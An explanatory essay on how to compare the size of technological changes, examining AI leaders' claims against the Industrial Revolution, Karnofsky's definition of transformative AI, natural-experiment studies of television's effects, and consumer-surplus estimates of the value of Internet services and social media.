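# Judging the size of a technological change by comparison with television, the Internet, modern medicine and the Industrial Revolution

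## What is being compared when technologies are ranked by size?

Historians, economists and forecasters often rank technologies by how much they changed the world. The usual reference points are television, the Internet, modern medicine and the Industrial Revolution, the move to mechanised production that began in Britain in the middle of the eighteenth century. They have recently added artificial intelligence (AI), generally near the top. These rankings have no common unit, so the order depends on the measure chosen. An economist can measure an invention by how much it added to national income, a demographer by the years of life it saved, and a sociologist by the hours of the day it took up.

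Public claims about the size of AI's impact rarely include a unit of measurement. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an audience at Davos in January 2018 that he thought of AI as "more profound than electricity or fire", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He repeated the comparison on American television five years later (*Fortune*, 2023). The closest he came to a measure at Davos was recalling that, growing up in India, he waited five years for a telephone that then changed his family's life. There is no obvious way to convert that change in daily life into a measure of output or health.

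Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is more guarded. Hinton (2025), in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, an essay for TIME, puts AI above computers and the Internet and calls it "perhaps, comparable to the Industrial Revolution", on a much faster timescale. (The headline drops the "perhaps".)

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution had, but 10 times faster", so over a decade instead of a century (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, July 2025). He then combines the two figures into "a 100X". In a Stanford talk whose transcript McDowell (2026) published, he gives the combined figure as "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and adds that this is probably an underestimate. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him applying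 the tenfold figures to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The figures are a forecast about that system, and today's AI may fall well short of them.

### Impact multiplied by speed

Hassabis's multiplication is arithmetically correct, but the product measures the rate of change. If the Industrial Revolution delivered one unit of change over a hundred years, it averaged a hundredth of a unit a year. Ten units over ten years averages one unit a year, which is a hundred times as fast, but the total change is only ten times as large. A change one-tenth the size of the Industrial Revolution that took about five weeks would also score 100, though hardly anyone would call it a hundred Industrial Revolutions.

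Speed determines how long workers, schools and legislatures have to adjust, and Hassabis mostly uses the figure to argue that society will find this transition harder to handle. But speed is separate from magnitude, so a ranking by size has to leave it out.

Hassabis's claim of ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution is ambiguous. If the Industrial Revolution raised average income from 1 to 10, in round numbers, its impact could mean the gain of 9. Ten times that gain is 90, which would raise income from today's 10 to 100, another tenfold rise and no larger in proportion than the original. Impact could also mean the tenfold rise itself, and ten of those in a row would multiply income by ten billion. Hassabis does not say which he means, and he may mean only "very much larger".

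### Which outcome, and how far it moves

Ranking technologies by size requires choosing which outcome to compare. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019), which discusses what "transformative" should mean, quotes an earlier definition by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". A technology can change one of these much more than the others. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between states but did little for anyone's income. A vaccine can add years of life with barely any effect on national income. A household that takes up television in place of cards may spend its evenings completely differently without any change in economic output.

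Sometimes the measures agree. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average gross domestic product (GDP) and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and both lines turn sharply upward at the Industrial Revolution, so it ranks high on either measure. For most technologies the measures agree less well, and people pick the comparison that suits the outcome they have in mind. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology on catastrophic risk, with the Industrial Revolution on work and productivity, and with personal computers, the Internet and mobile phones on the gradual spread of computing. All three analogies could hold at once, so someone who calls AI as big as the Internet does not contradict someone who calls it as dangerous as the nuclear bomb.

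Once the outcome is fixed, a change can still be large in two ways. Breadth is how many areas of life it reaches, and extremity is how much it changes them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the difference with electricity, which altered nearly every part of life, and nuclear technology, which drastically altered a few parts, above all warfare. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), similarly judges a development's importance by how many people it affects and how deeply. Counting people can give a different answer from counting areas of life, though, since a malaria drug might reach hundreds of millions of people but affect only their health.

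Economists call the broad kind a general purpose technology, meaning one that has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. Electricity is an example, since the same socket can run a lamp, a refrigerator and devices that nobody foresaw when the house was wired. The steam engine and the computer also qualify. The label describes breadth, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that a technology can earn it without changing overall measures of human progress very much. Hassabis's description of AI as "maybe the general purpose technology" therefore does not by itself imply a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution. There is also no agreed way to weigh breadth against extremity. Whether a 1 percent improvement in ten areas of life equals a 10 percent improvement in one depends on which areas they are and whom they affect.

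Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because states cannot unlearn how to build them. The condition is more useful for deciding whether a change qualifies as transformative than for measuring its size. Their own example of a locked-in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is still used by most people despite a common belief that its layout is poor. It is a lasting change but a small one. The Black Death is closer to the opposite case. Makrehchi writes that it caused a labour shortage and reordered society but did not permanently alter systems of government.

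When a technology permanently affects economic output, it matters whether it has a level effect, which raises output once, or a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output keeps rising. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, one invention might raise output by 10 percent immediately without changing growth, while another adds nothing at first but raises growth to 2.5 percent. Output is higher with the first invention for nineteen years. After a century, the first still leaves output 10 percent above the old path, while the second leaves it about 63 percent above. Growth is also the main reason Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give for historians' special treatment of the Industrial Revolution. The world had seen bursts of prosperity before, but this one is commonly thought to have begun self-sustaining growth.

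### What would have happened otherwise, and by when

A gross count includes everything people do with a technology. The alternative is to subtract the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology, including people's use of the next best substitute. If a commuter takes a twenty-minute bus ride but could cycle the same route in thirty minutes, the bus saves ten minutes and keeps the commuter dry when it rains. A gross count would include the whole journey, and perhaps the salary the commuter earns at work.

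Removing a technology now and never having developed it are different counterfactuals that are easy to confuse. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that eliminating electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. That is true, but it measures how much people depend on electricity today, since a sudden loss would leave them no time to find substitutes. Had nobody ever developed electrical power, people would have spent the past century improving gas lighting, steam and compressed air, and the shortfall today would be a different size, probably smaller.

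Technologies also depend on one another. In 2018 Gizmodo objected to Pichai's remark on the grounds that the servers running AI depend on fire and electricity. The objection is a little unfair, since a later invention can matter more than the one it depends on, but it does expose a problem with gross counts. If electricity gets credit for everything that needs it, it gets credit for AI too, and AI can never overtake it. Comparing the two makes sense only in terms of what each added to the world as it was when it arrived.

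The date of the count can also reverse a ranking. General purpose technologies often raise productivity late, after people have improved the original invention and built the other things it needs, so an early count comes out low. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that economists he talks to are sceptical and ask where AI shows up in GDP. He answered that it will be ten times the Industrial Revolution. The economists are asking about the present and he is describing a future decade, so both could turn out to be right. The historical comparators have long records. For AI, a low count today is weak evidence of a low final count, and even a confident forecast does not measure its effects.

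### A medium, a network, a set of practices and a period

The four standard comparators are different kinds of things. Television is a medium for delivering pictures and sound. The Internet is a network whose value to each user depends on who and what else is connected, and it now carries a good deal of television. Modern medicine is a collection of practices, from vaccination to surgery, with no single inventor or starting date. The Industrial Revolution is a period that includes many technologies as well as everything else that happened in Britain at the time.

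Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a scheme, due largely to Robert Ayres, that divides the time since 1770 into five technological transformations. Ayres identifies the first two, the large-scale use of coal and then the application of steam to textiles and railways, with the first Industrial Revolution. The Internet shares the fifth with the computer. Asking whether the Internet was as big as the Industrial Revolution therefore compares part of one transformation with two whole ones, and usually with the growth that followed them too. It might be fairer to compare the Industrial Revolution with "computing and telecommunications since 1980". Defining a technology more broadly makes it bigger before anyone has measured anything, and medicine has always benefited from a very broad definition.

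Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any single technology has produced a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, so claiming that size for one invention is a stronger claim than it sounds. Steam power is the obvious candidate, but scholars disagree about how much weight it deserves. The objection might not apply to AI, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest is less a single technology than an underlying method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. That view is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it should compare AI with electricity and all its appliances rather than with the light bulb.

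### Transformative AI

Karnofsky's 2016 essay contains the best-known attempt to estimate in advance how large a change AI could bring. To find the developments that could matter most, he proposed starting from the most significant events in history and asking whether anything in a given field could compare. He expected that most fields would have nothing comparable, but thought AI might. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

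Since that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a development satisfies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything necessary that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, where that technology eventually gets wide credit as the most significant driver of a transition on this scale.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of total world wages, or both.
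- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that is advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition itself.

Nothing here requires a machine that resembles a human mind. A system that beat people only at reading scientific papers and designing experiments might qualify. But the detail helps less than it first appears to, because the descriptions of scientific research and of surveillance or weapons both use the phrase that needed explaining, "a transition on this scale". Only the description of jobs and wages includes an independent number, and that number concerns what AI systems could do. A system could therefore meet it on the day of its release, before any employer had changed anything. Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks that whatever meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the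 rough one.

In a short 2019 note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, taking it to mean a much smaller change. He suspects that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is partly to blame. He relies on his organisation's experience, not a survey, but the explanation is plausible, because calling something the fourth revolution treats the second and third as peers of the first. Muehlhauser charted six long-run measures of human well-being and power, and on them the change that followed the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than any that accompanied the second or third, the Scientific Revolution, the Black Death or the two world wars. "The next industrial revolution", the phrase in Hinton's headline, can thus mean either the greatest change in recorded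 history or something closer to the far smaller revolutions that followed the first.

Muehlhauser also separates when an impact becomes more or less locked in from when it arrives. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He expected that by then there might be little chance of stopping the impact, not necessarily that the world would have felt its full effect. GDP figures for 2036 therefore would not test his prediction.

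Neither Muehlhauser nor Karnofsky requires the change to be good. Karnofsky's list allows for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Muehlhauser compares a plague and two world wars with the Scientific Revolution on size alone. Hinton's essay predicts huge gains in productivity as well as greater inequality, cybercrime and biological warfare. Combining benefits and harms into one net figure would hide most of this. A technology that saved a million lives and killed a million other people would score zero, the same as a technology that nobody ever used.

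## How much did television change?

Television is the best of the four comparisons for measuring changes in how people spend their time and behave. People watch it for hours every day, and it reached different American towns in different years, so economists can compare places with and without it. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) uses this comparison to study voting, and *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) uses it to study children's schooling. Both papers also describe how quickly Americans adopted television.

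Regulators licensed full commercial broadcasting in July 1941, but within a year the government banned new stations to save materials for the war, and Americans had fewer than 20,000 sets in use until the war ended. Ownership grew rapidly after 1948. In the largest metropolitan counties, Gentzkow reports, 20 percent of households had a set in 1950 and 80 percent had one in 1955. Poorer and less educated families were not far behind. In polls cited by Gentzkow and Shapiro, ownership rose between 1949 and 1955 from 8 to 82 percent among people who had finished high school, and from 4 to 66 percent among those who had not. The national figure reached 87 percent by 1960 even though sets were expensive, which makes television a high standard for judging the adoption of AI.

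Households with a set already watched for four and a half hours a day in 1950, and for more than six by 1975. Those are household totals, so they overstate what any one person watched. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025 Americans aged 15 and over watched television for an average of 2.61 hours a day and slept for 9.03. Television therefore took about 17 percent of their 14.97 waking hours, which adds up to about 950 hours a year, or 64 full waking days. It was half of all their leisure time, and nearly as much as the 3.03 hours a day they spent working, on an average that includes retired people and days off.

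The survey records only a person's main activity, so a television playing in the background while someone cooks does not count. It also has a six-week gap in the autumn of 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Some programmes now arrive over the Internet, so part of the 17 percent could be attributed to either television or the Internet.

These are gross figures, which don't allow for what people would have done without television. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a 1959 survey in which Schramm, Lyle and Parker compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-grade children in the town with television watched it for an hour and forty minutes a day. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 minutes less listening to the radio, 20 minutes less reading and watching films, 33 minutes less playing and 13 minutes less sleeping,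 which together account for all of the viewing time. More than half of the viewing replaced other media, so the net change in these children's days was closer to 45 minutes.

### Comparing early and late places

Viewing hours do not measure television's effect on viewers. Comparing heavy viewers with light ones does not isolate that effect either, because families who watch a lot differ from other families in income, education and much else. When Gentzkow and Shapiro made this comparison using a large 1965 survey of American schoolchildren, television viewing was associated with significantly higher or significantly lower test scores, depending on which family characteristics they adjusted for.

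A natural experiment avoids the problem by using an outside event that gives a technology to some places before others, for reasons unconnected with the outcome under study. American television had such an event. In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed stations, stopped issuing licences because it had placed stations too close together and their signals were interfering. It did not resume until April 1952, so many towns that might have had television in 1949 waited years for it.

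Gentzkow and Shapiro illustrate the comparison with two imaginary cities, an early one that gets television in 1948 and a late one that gets it in 1954. In 1965 researchers test pupils in both cities who were born in 1948, 1951 and 1954. Everyone in the early city grew up with television. In the late city the youngest pupils did too, but the middle group had none until the age of three and the oldest had none until six. If early viewing harms children, the oldest pupils in the late city should do unusually well compared with the youngest. Older pupils might differ from younger ones for other reasons, so the researchers subtract the gap between the same age groups in the early city. Suppose the oldest lead the youngest by 3 points in the late city and by 1 point in the early one. The 2-point difference is the estimated effect of missing television in early childhood.

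The subtraction works only if the two cities would otherwise have followed the same path, and there is some reason to doubt this because broadcasters went to large, rich markets first. The freeze widened the gaps between early and late places without changing the order much. Gentzkow deals with this by comparing rural counties within range of a big city's signal with equally rural counties out of range, which removes most of the difference between city and country life. Newton County, Indiana, for example, had 27 people per square mile and no sizable town, but it got television when Chicago did because it was within range of Chicago's signal.

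### Voting and schooling in the United States

Gentzkow collected data on turnout in congressional elections from 1940 to 1972 for 3,081 counties. He compared each county with its own past and with other counties in the same region and year, allowing for population, income and earlier turnout. Each additional year of television lowered turnout in midterm elections by about 0.2 percentage points, or 2 points a decade. In presidential years the estimate was about a third of the size and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

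He then estimated that without television, turnout in off-year elections outside the South would have been 5.6 points higher by 1970. That is about half of the 11-point fall in turnout between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. Other versions of his model gave estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, or roughly 37 to 86 percent of the fall, and he advises "a great deal of caution" about the size of the effect. The evidence that there was some effect is stronger. When he divided the counties into thirds by population, income and four other characteristics and analysed each third separately, all eighteen estimates of television's effect were negative and seventeen were statistically significant.

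Turnout probably fell because television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried far more local politics. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who had voted in a House race, those in counties with television were 34 points less likely to be able to name a candidate. This would also explain why turnout fell most in off-year elections, when the national networks had no presidential race to cover.

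Television had almost no effect on children's test scores. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the 1965 tests of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12, and estimated how many years each pupil's household had owned a set between the ages of two and six. Parents who bought a set early may have differed from parents who waited, so the estimate uses only the differences in exposure predicted by the date of the first local station. An extra year of television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 of a point on a test scaled like an IQ test. The data rule out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. By comparison, the Perry Preschool programme, an experiment in early education for poor children, raised later scores by about 0.25 standard deviations for each year of attendance.

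Gains in reading and general knowledge were larger than average, though only marginally significant, and they were largest for children whose mothers had not finished high school or whose families mainly spoke another language. The study's explanation is that the effect of television depends on what it replaces. A programme in English may teach a child more than an afternoon with nobody to talk to in English, but less than an afternoon with a parent who reads aloud. The study covers only the later effects of preschool viewing in the 1950s, so it cannot settle questions about teenagers or about what children watch now.

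### Women's status in India and fertility in Brazil

Television may change people more when it shows them a way of life unlike their own. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed the same individuals in rural India for three years while cable television was reaching their villages. After cable arrived, people were significantly less likely to describe domestic violence against women as acceptable, and their stated preference for sons weakened. These are survey answers, and viewers might learn from television which answers sound respectable before changing anything at home. The timing is also easier to question than in the American studies, because cable operators go where they expect customers, and attitudes in those villages may already have been changing.

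Births are harder to misreport. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea studied the spread across Brazil of Globo, the main producer of the country's soap operas, whose fictional families were much smaller than real ones. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, and they matched its arrival to census records from 1970 to 1991. According to the main estimate, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, from about 10 percent to 9.5, roughly the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, as one would expect if women were deciding to stop after fewer children.

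Two further findings from La Ferrara and colleagues link the fall in births to the programmes themselves. Parents within reach of the signal were more likely to name their children after soap opera characters, and the arrival of a rival network that relied on imported shows had no significant effect on births. Much of the effect was therefore due to the scripts, which makes it harder to say what television itself did. The effect was also a small part of a large trend. Globo accounts for only about 7 percent of the fall in Brazilian fertility over the period, and the rest would presumably have happened without it.

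### Putnam's claim about civic life

The political scientist Robert Putnam made a much broader claim about television in *Bowling Alone* (2000). He argued that it was one of the main reasons Americans had withdrawn from clubs, public meetings and one another's company in the later twentieth century. Current time use is consistent with his account. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, Americans spend 35 minutes a day socialising as a main activity and more than four times as long watching television. But without television, they might have spent some of that time listening to the radio rather than socialising, as people did in the Canadian town that had no television.

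Gentzkow's results support part of Putnam's case, since television reduced voter turnout by enough to matter. But the pattern looks more like an effect of losing local news than of people generally staying at home more, which should have lowered turnout in presidential years as well. The comparison is imperfect because presidential elections attract people who need little encouragement to vote. Turnout is also only one part of civic life, and none of the four studies measures club membership, trust between neighbours or attendance at meetings, so they offer no evidence either way on most of what Putnam described. On schooling, the evidence from preschool viewing goes against critics who blamed television for falling verbal scores.

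### Effects that reach every place at once

Comparing places that got television early with places that got it late can detect only effects that differ between them. Suppose television lowers turnout by 2 points in counties that have it, and also changes national campaigns in a way that lowers turnout by another 3 points everywhere. Turnout then falls by 5 points in the early counties and by 3 in the late ones, which don't have television yet. The comparison measures only the 2-point difference, and the larger effect is counted as part of the period's general trend.

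National politics has many effects like this. If a party nominates a candidate because he looks good on camera, his name is on the ballot in every county, including counties with no television sets. If campaigns need more money to pay for broadcasts, donors gain influence over laws that apply everywhere. The method works well for narrower political questions. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared towns with and without the conservative channel Fox News on their cable systems, and found that it gained Republicans 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. If the channel had also changed what Republicans stood for nationally, voters in both sets of towns would have faced the same changed party, and the comparison would have missed that effect. The measured effect can't be treated as a minimum either, because a nationwide effect could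 go in the opposite direction. For example, televised debates might have raised interest in politics across the whole country.

The comparison also stops working once the late places get television, because nowhere is left without it. Gentzkow tried to estimate whether the effect on turnout faded, and found that it would disappear after 6 years under one set of assumptions and after 93 under another. The method therefore works best for the first decade or so of a technology, and television has now been around for more than seven decades.

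### Many hours and little output

Television must rank near the top of modern inventions by the share of waking life it takes up. Its contribution to measured output is much smaller, mainly because gross domestic product counts what people pay for, and broadcast viewers pay almost nothing by the hour. Watching for four hours instead of two adds a little to the electricity bill. Stations earned their money from advertisers, and national accounts treat an advertisement for soap as a cost of selling soap, so it enters output through the soap's price. Advertising spending was also small relative to the time people spent watching. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that advertisers in 1951 were spending $400,000 a week to reach children. That is about $21 million a year, or 14 cents per person in a country of roughly 150 million, at a time when surveys found schoolchildren watching for around three hours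 a day.

Television could even reduce measured output. When a family watched a free broadcast instead of going to the cinema, national consumption fell by the price of the tickets, although the family presumably preferred to stay at home. Output does include sets, cable subscriptions and the wages of people who make programmes, but watching television does not obviously make people more productive at work the way electric motors did in factories. The low figure for output therefore leaves out most of what viewers got from television. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Hours of viewing are a poor substitute for it, because people watch many programmes that they would not pay to see.

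## How much is the Internet worth to the people who use it?

Much of what people get from the Internet is free, so GDP misses most of its value, as it did with broadcast television. GDP includes spending on broadband and phones, but a web search adds nothing to it directly. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note that the information sector made up about 4 to 5 percent of American GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. A family that reads Wikipedia instead of buying an encyclopedia even lowers GDP, as families did when they gave up the cinema for television.

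The missing value is consumer surplus. Someone who would have paid up to $100 for a pair of shoes but gets them for $70 has a surplus of $30. Economists calculate the surplus for a whole market from a demand curve, which shows how many people would buy at each price. Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 a month for an online map. At a price of $25, three of them subscribe. They spend $75, and their surplus is $25 plus $15 plus $5, or $45. If the company then makes the map free, all five use it and the surplus rises to $150, while recorded spending falls to zero. Users are $105 better off and the company has lost $75, so the net gain is $30, which is what the map is worth to the two people who didn't subscribe at $25.

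Economists can estimate an ordinary product's demand curve by watching how sales change with its price. A free service has no price to change, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors offered people money to stop using it.

### Paying people to give up a service

In 2016 and 2017, researchers offered a representative sample of American Facebook users money to give up Facebook for a month. Each person saw one offer, between $1 and $1,000. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the median is the price at which half would accept. This method measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up. The median was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error overlap too much to conclude that Facebook had lost value.

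To discourage careless answers, the researchers promised to carry out the choices of one in every 200 respondents. Someone who needs $60 to leave Facebook has no reason to accept $50 if the offer might be real. But enforcement was weak. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers needed permission to check when a person had last logged in, and that only one of the ten people selected gave it. Participants who expected nobody to check may have accepted less than they would have wanted for really leaving.

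To value whole categories of service, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used about 65,000 responses to one-question online surveys about hypothetical choices. The table shows the median payment people said they would need in order to give up each category for a year.

| Category | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $14,760 | $17,530 |
| Email | $6,139 | $8,414 |
| Maps | $2,693 | $3,648 |
| Video | $991 | $1,173 |
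| Online shopping | $634 | $842 |
| Social media | $205 | $322 |
| Music | $140 | $168 |
| Instant messaging | $135 | $155 |

The researchers suggest that people value search and email so highly partly because many need them for work. The value of a service also depends on what could replace it. In a laboratory study of European students, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month, over three times what the median American wanted for a year without any instant messaging. The samples and methods differ, but the students said they used WhatsApp to organise their lives with family, friends and classmates, while an American without a messaging app could probably still send an ordinary text. The students' median value for Twitter was zero, which means that at least half would have given it up for nothing, though a minority may have valued it highly.

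### Paying with time

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006) had earlier valued the Internet by the time people spend on it, without asking anyone to name a price. An hour online takes the place of something else a person could have done, and that hour is worth more to someone who earns $50 an hour than to someone who earns $15. If people whose time is worth more spend fewer hours online, the difference can be used to estimate a demand curve. Equitable Growth's *How much is the Internet worth to the average American?* (2015) reports their estimate of consumer surplus as 2 percent of annual income and calls it a probable lower limit, because many more people had gone online since. Two percent of a $60,000 income is $1,200 a year.

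The method has the advantage of using what people do rather than what they say. But it has to assume that high earners and low earners would otherwise want similar amounts of the Internet, and they may not. It also leaves out the irritation of advertisements, which could be a further hidden price. On Facebook this seems to be small. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared users who saw advertisements with a random group who had seen none in their feeds, and found no significant difference in how much 53,083 users valued the service. (Several of the authors work for Meta, which owns Facebook.)

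*The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Oh, 2012) also valued free Internet services by the time people spend on them, and put the gain to American consumers at over $100 billion a year, significantly more than the gain it found for television. In a ranking exercise, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeatedly showed people short lists of possible losses, including cuts in salary, and asked which would be best and worst. Losing the whole Internet for a year ranked as worse than losing every television in the home, which ranked as worse than losing a smartphone or search engines.

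### Accepting and paying

In the same ranking, a year without search engines was less bad than earning $1,000 less, but the median respondent to the hypothetical survey wanted $17,530 to give them up. The two methods put services in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91, but their dollar amounts differ greatly.

Much of the difference comes from what people were asked. The ranking is closer to willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Allcott and colleagues cite a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which the median respondent would pay $1 a month for Facebook but wanted $59 to stop using it. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. People also resent a new charge for something that has always been free, so the $1 may be partly a protest. I would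 not put much trust in either number as a measure of Facebook's value, and I would trust the ratio between them even less.

Willingness to accept is the amount that would compensate people for losing the Internet, while willingness to pay is the amount they would give to get it if they didn't have it. Both measures are legitimate, but a ranking of technologies has to use the same one throughout, or inventions measured by willingness to accept will rank higher for that reason alone.

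The answers also shift for reasons that have little to do with the value of the service. When Allcott and colleagues told some participants that they would get $102 for a month without Facebook, those people raised their price for the following month, apparently because the figure had stuck in their minds. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) also warns that multiplying a monthly value by twelve may overstate the value of a year. At the 2017 monthly rate, a year without Facebook would come to $453, more than the $322 that people wanted for a year without any social media, although only the first sample consisted entirely of Facebook users.

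### Why the values do not add up

The eight medians for 2017 add up to $32,252, more than half of American GDP per person at the time. In the ranking exercise, people placed losing the entire Internet for a year between losing $1,000 and losing $5,000 of salary. The gap between what people would accept to give up a service and what they would pay to keep it probably explains a good deal of the difference. But the sum would be wrong even if everyone answered perfectly, because each question is about losing one service while keeping all the others.

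Suppose an office worker needs both email and search to do her job, which is worth $10,000 a year more to her than the next best job she could get. She would want $10,000 a year to give up email, and the same to give up search, because she would lose the job in either case. Adding the two amounts gives $20,000, but $10,000 would compensate her for losing both, since she can lose the job only once.

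When services are close substitutes, adding up their separate values gives too low a total. If two search engines are equally good and searching is worth $500 a year, losing one costs the user nothing, but losing both costs $500. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors avoided this error by asking about all search engines together, but that doesn't solve the problem in the office worker's case. They point out that their total is close to an estimate based on the prices of devices and the data people use, which is some support for its rough size.

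Equitable Growth's *The Past Two Decades* quotes the obvious alternative of asking what people would pay to avoid losing the Internet altogether. That removes the adding-up problem, but people must still imagine a life they have not tried, and they may forget that they would adapt. Someone sent back to 1980 would miss the web badly at first, but would presumably start using substitutes such as newspapers and road atlases.

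### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in which people actually gave up Facebook. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 2,743 American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Weighted to match Facebook's users, the median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Across 172 million American users, the mean implies a consumer surplus of $31 billion over four weeks.

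They then randomly chose some of the 61 percent of participants who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to leave. The researchers checked their public profiles and found that over 90 percent had complied. Leaving freed an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their views on policy became less polarised. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly 25 to 40 percent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. About 80 percent said the break had been good for them.

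So people demanded a lot of money to do something that made them slightly happier. One explanation is that they had misjudged how much they would miss Facebook. After four weeks away, the group that had left lowered its price for staying off another month by up to 14 percent, relative to the group that had kept using it. But lowering the $31 billion estimate by 14 percent would still leave about $27 billion. People may also want more from Facebook than happiness, and someone might reasonably accept a worse mood to stay in touch with relatives or follow the news. The well-being results also exclude the people who valued Facebook most, and they show only what happens when one person leaves while everyone else stays.

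### Products that users would rather nobody had

That last condition matters a great deal for social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To leave on their own, users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if every participating student at their university would be deactivated, themselves included, the average user would have paid $24 for that to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. A 2023 version of the paper put these payments at $28 and $10.

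The ordinary measure of surplus compares using TikTok with not using it while everyone else does. Someone who is left out in this way misses jokes, plans and gossip, and is worse off than if TikTok did not exist. On the study's averages, being the only one left out makes a user $79 worse off than being on a campus without TikTok. Joining recovers $55 of that, which is the measured surplus, but the user is still $24 worse off than if nobody had it. This can happen without anyone being addicted or mistaken, because each student is better off joining once the others have.

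*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that among students who wished a platform could be switched off for everyone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram. Map apps, which people don't use for fear of missing out, kept a large positive value even when the question was about switching them off for everyone.

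The evidence that users want the platforms gone for good is weaker. Sixty percent of TikTok users would have paid for the campus-wide break, but only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may want a month off together without wanting to abolish it. The sample was also limited to students, and only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. These findings have little effect on the estimate for the Internet as a whole, because social media accounts for only about 1 percent of the $32,252 total. Even if its value were negative, the value of search, email and maps would remain.

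### Indoor plumbing

The economist Robert Gordon doubts that digital technology has raised living standards as much as earlier inventions did. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he proposed a simpler test. People can keep everything invented up to 2002, along with running water and indoor toilets, or they can have everything invented since, including Facebook and the iPad, but must carry in their water and use an outhouse. Most people choose the first option.

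The usual reply is that Gordon compares the whole value of plumbing, built up over more than a century, with only ten years of additions to information technology. Comparing the whole Internet with the last ten years of improvements to toilets would favor the Internet in the same way. The 2002 cut-off also lets people keep search engines and email, the two services that respondents valued most in 2017. Since Gordon's argument is about growth, a fairer test would compare a recent decade's additions with those of a decade when plumbing was spreading.

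The reply is right about the test, but plumbing is still worth more than the Internet in total. In the ranking by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a year without toilets at home was worse than losing $20,000 of salary, while a year without any Internet was less bad than losing $5,000. The ranking measures how much people depend on each now. It may exaggerate what plumbing added when it arrived, because few city flats today have room for an outdoor toilet as an alternative. It may also exaggerate what the Internet added, because banks and employers now expect everyone to be online.

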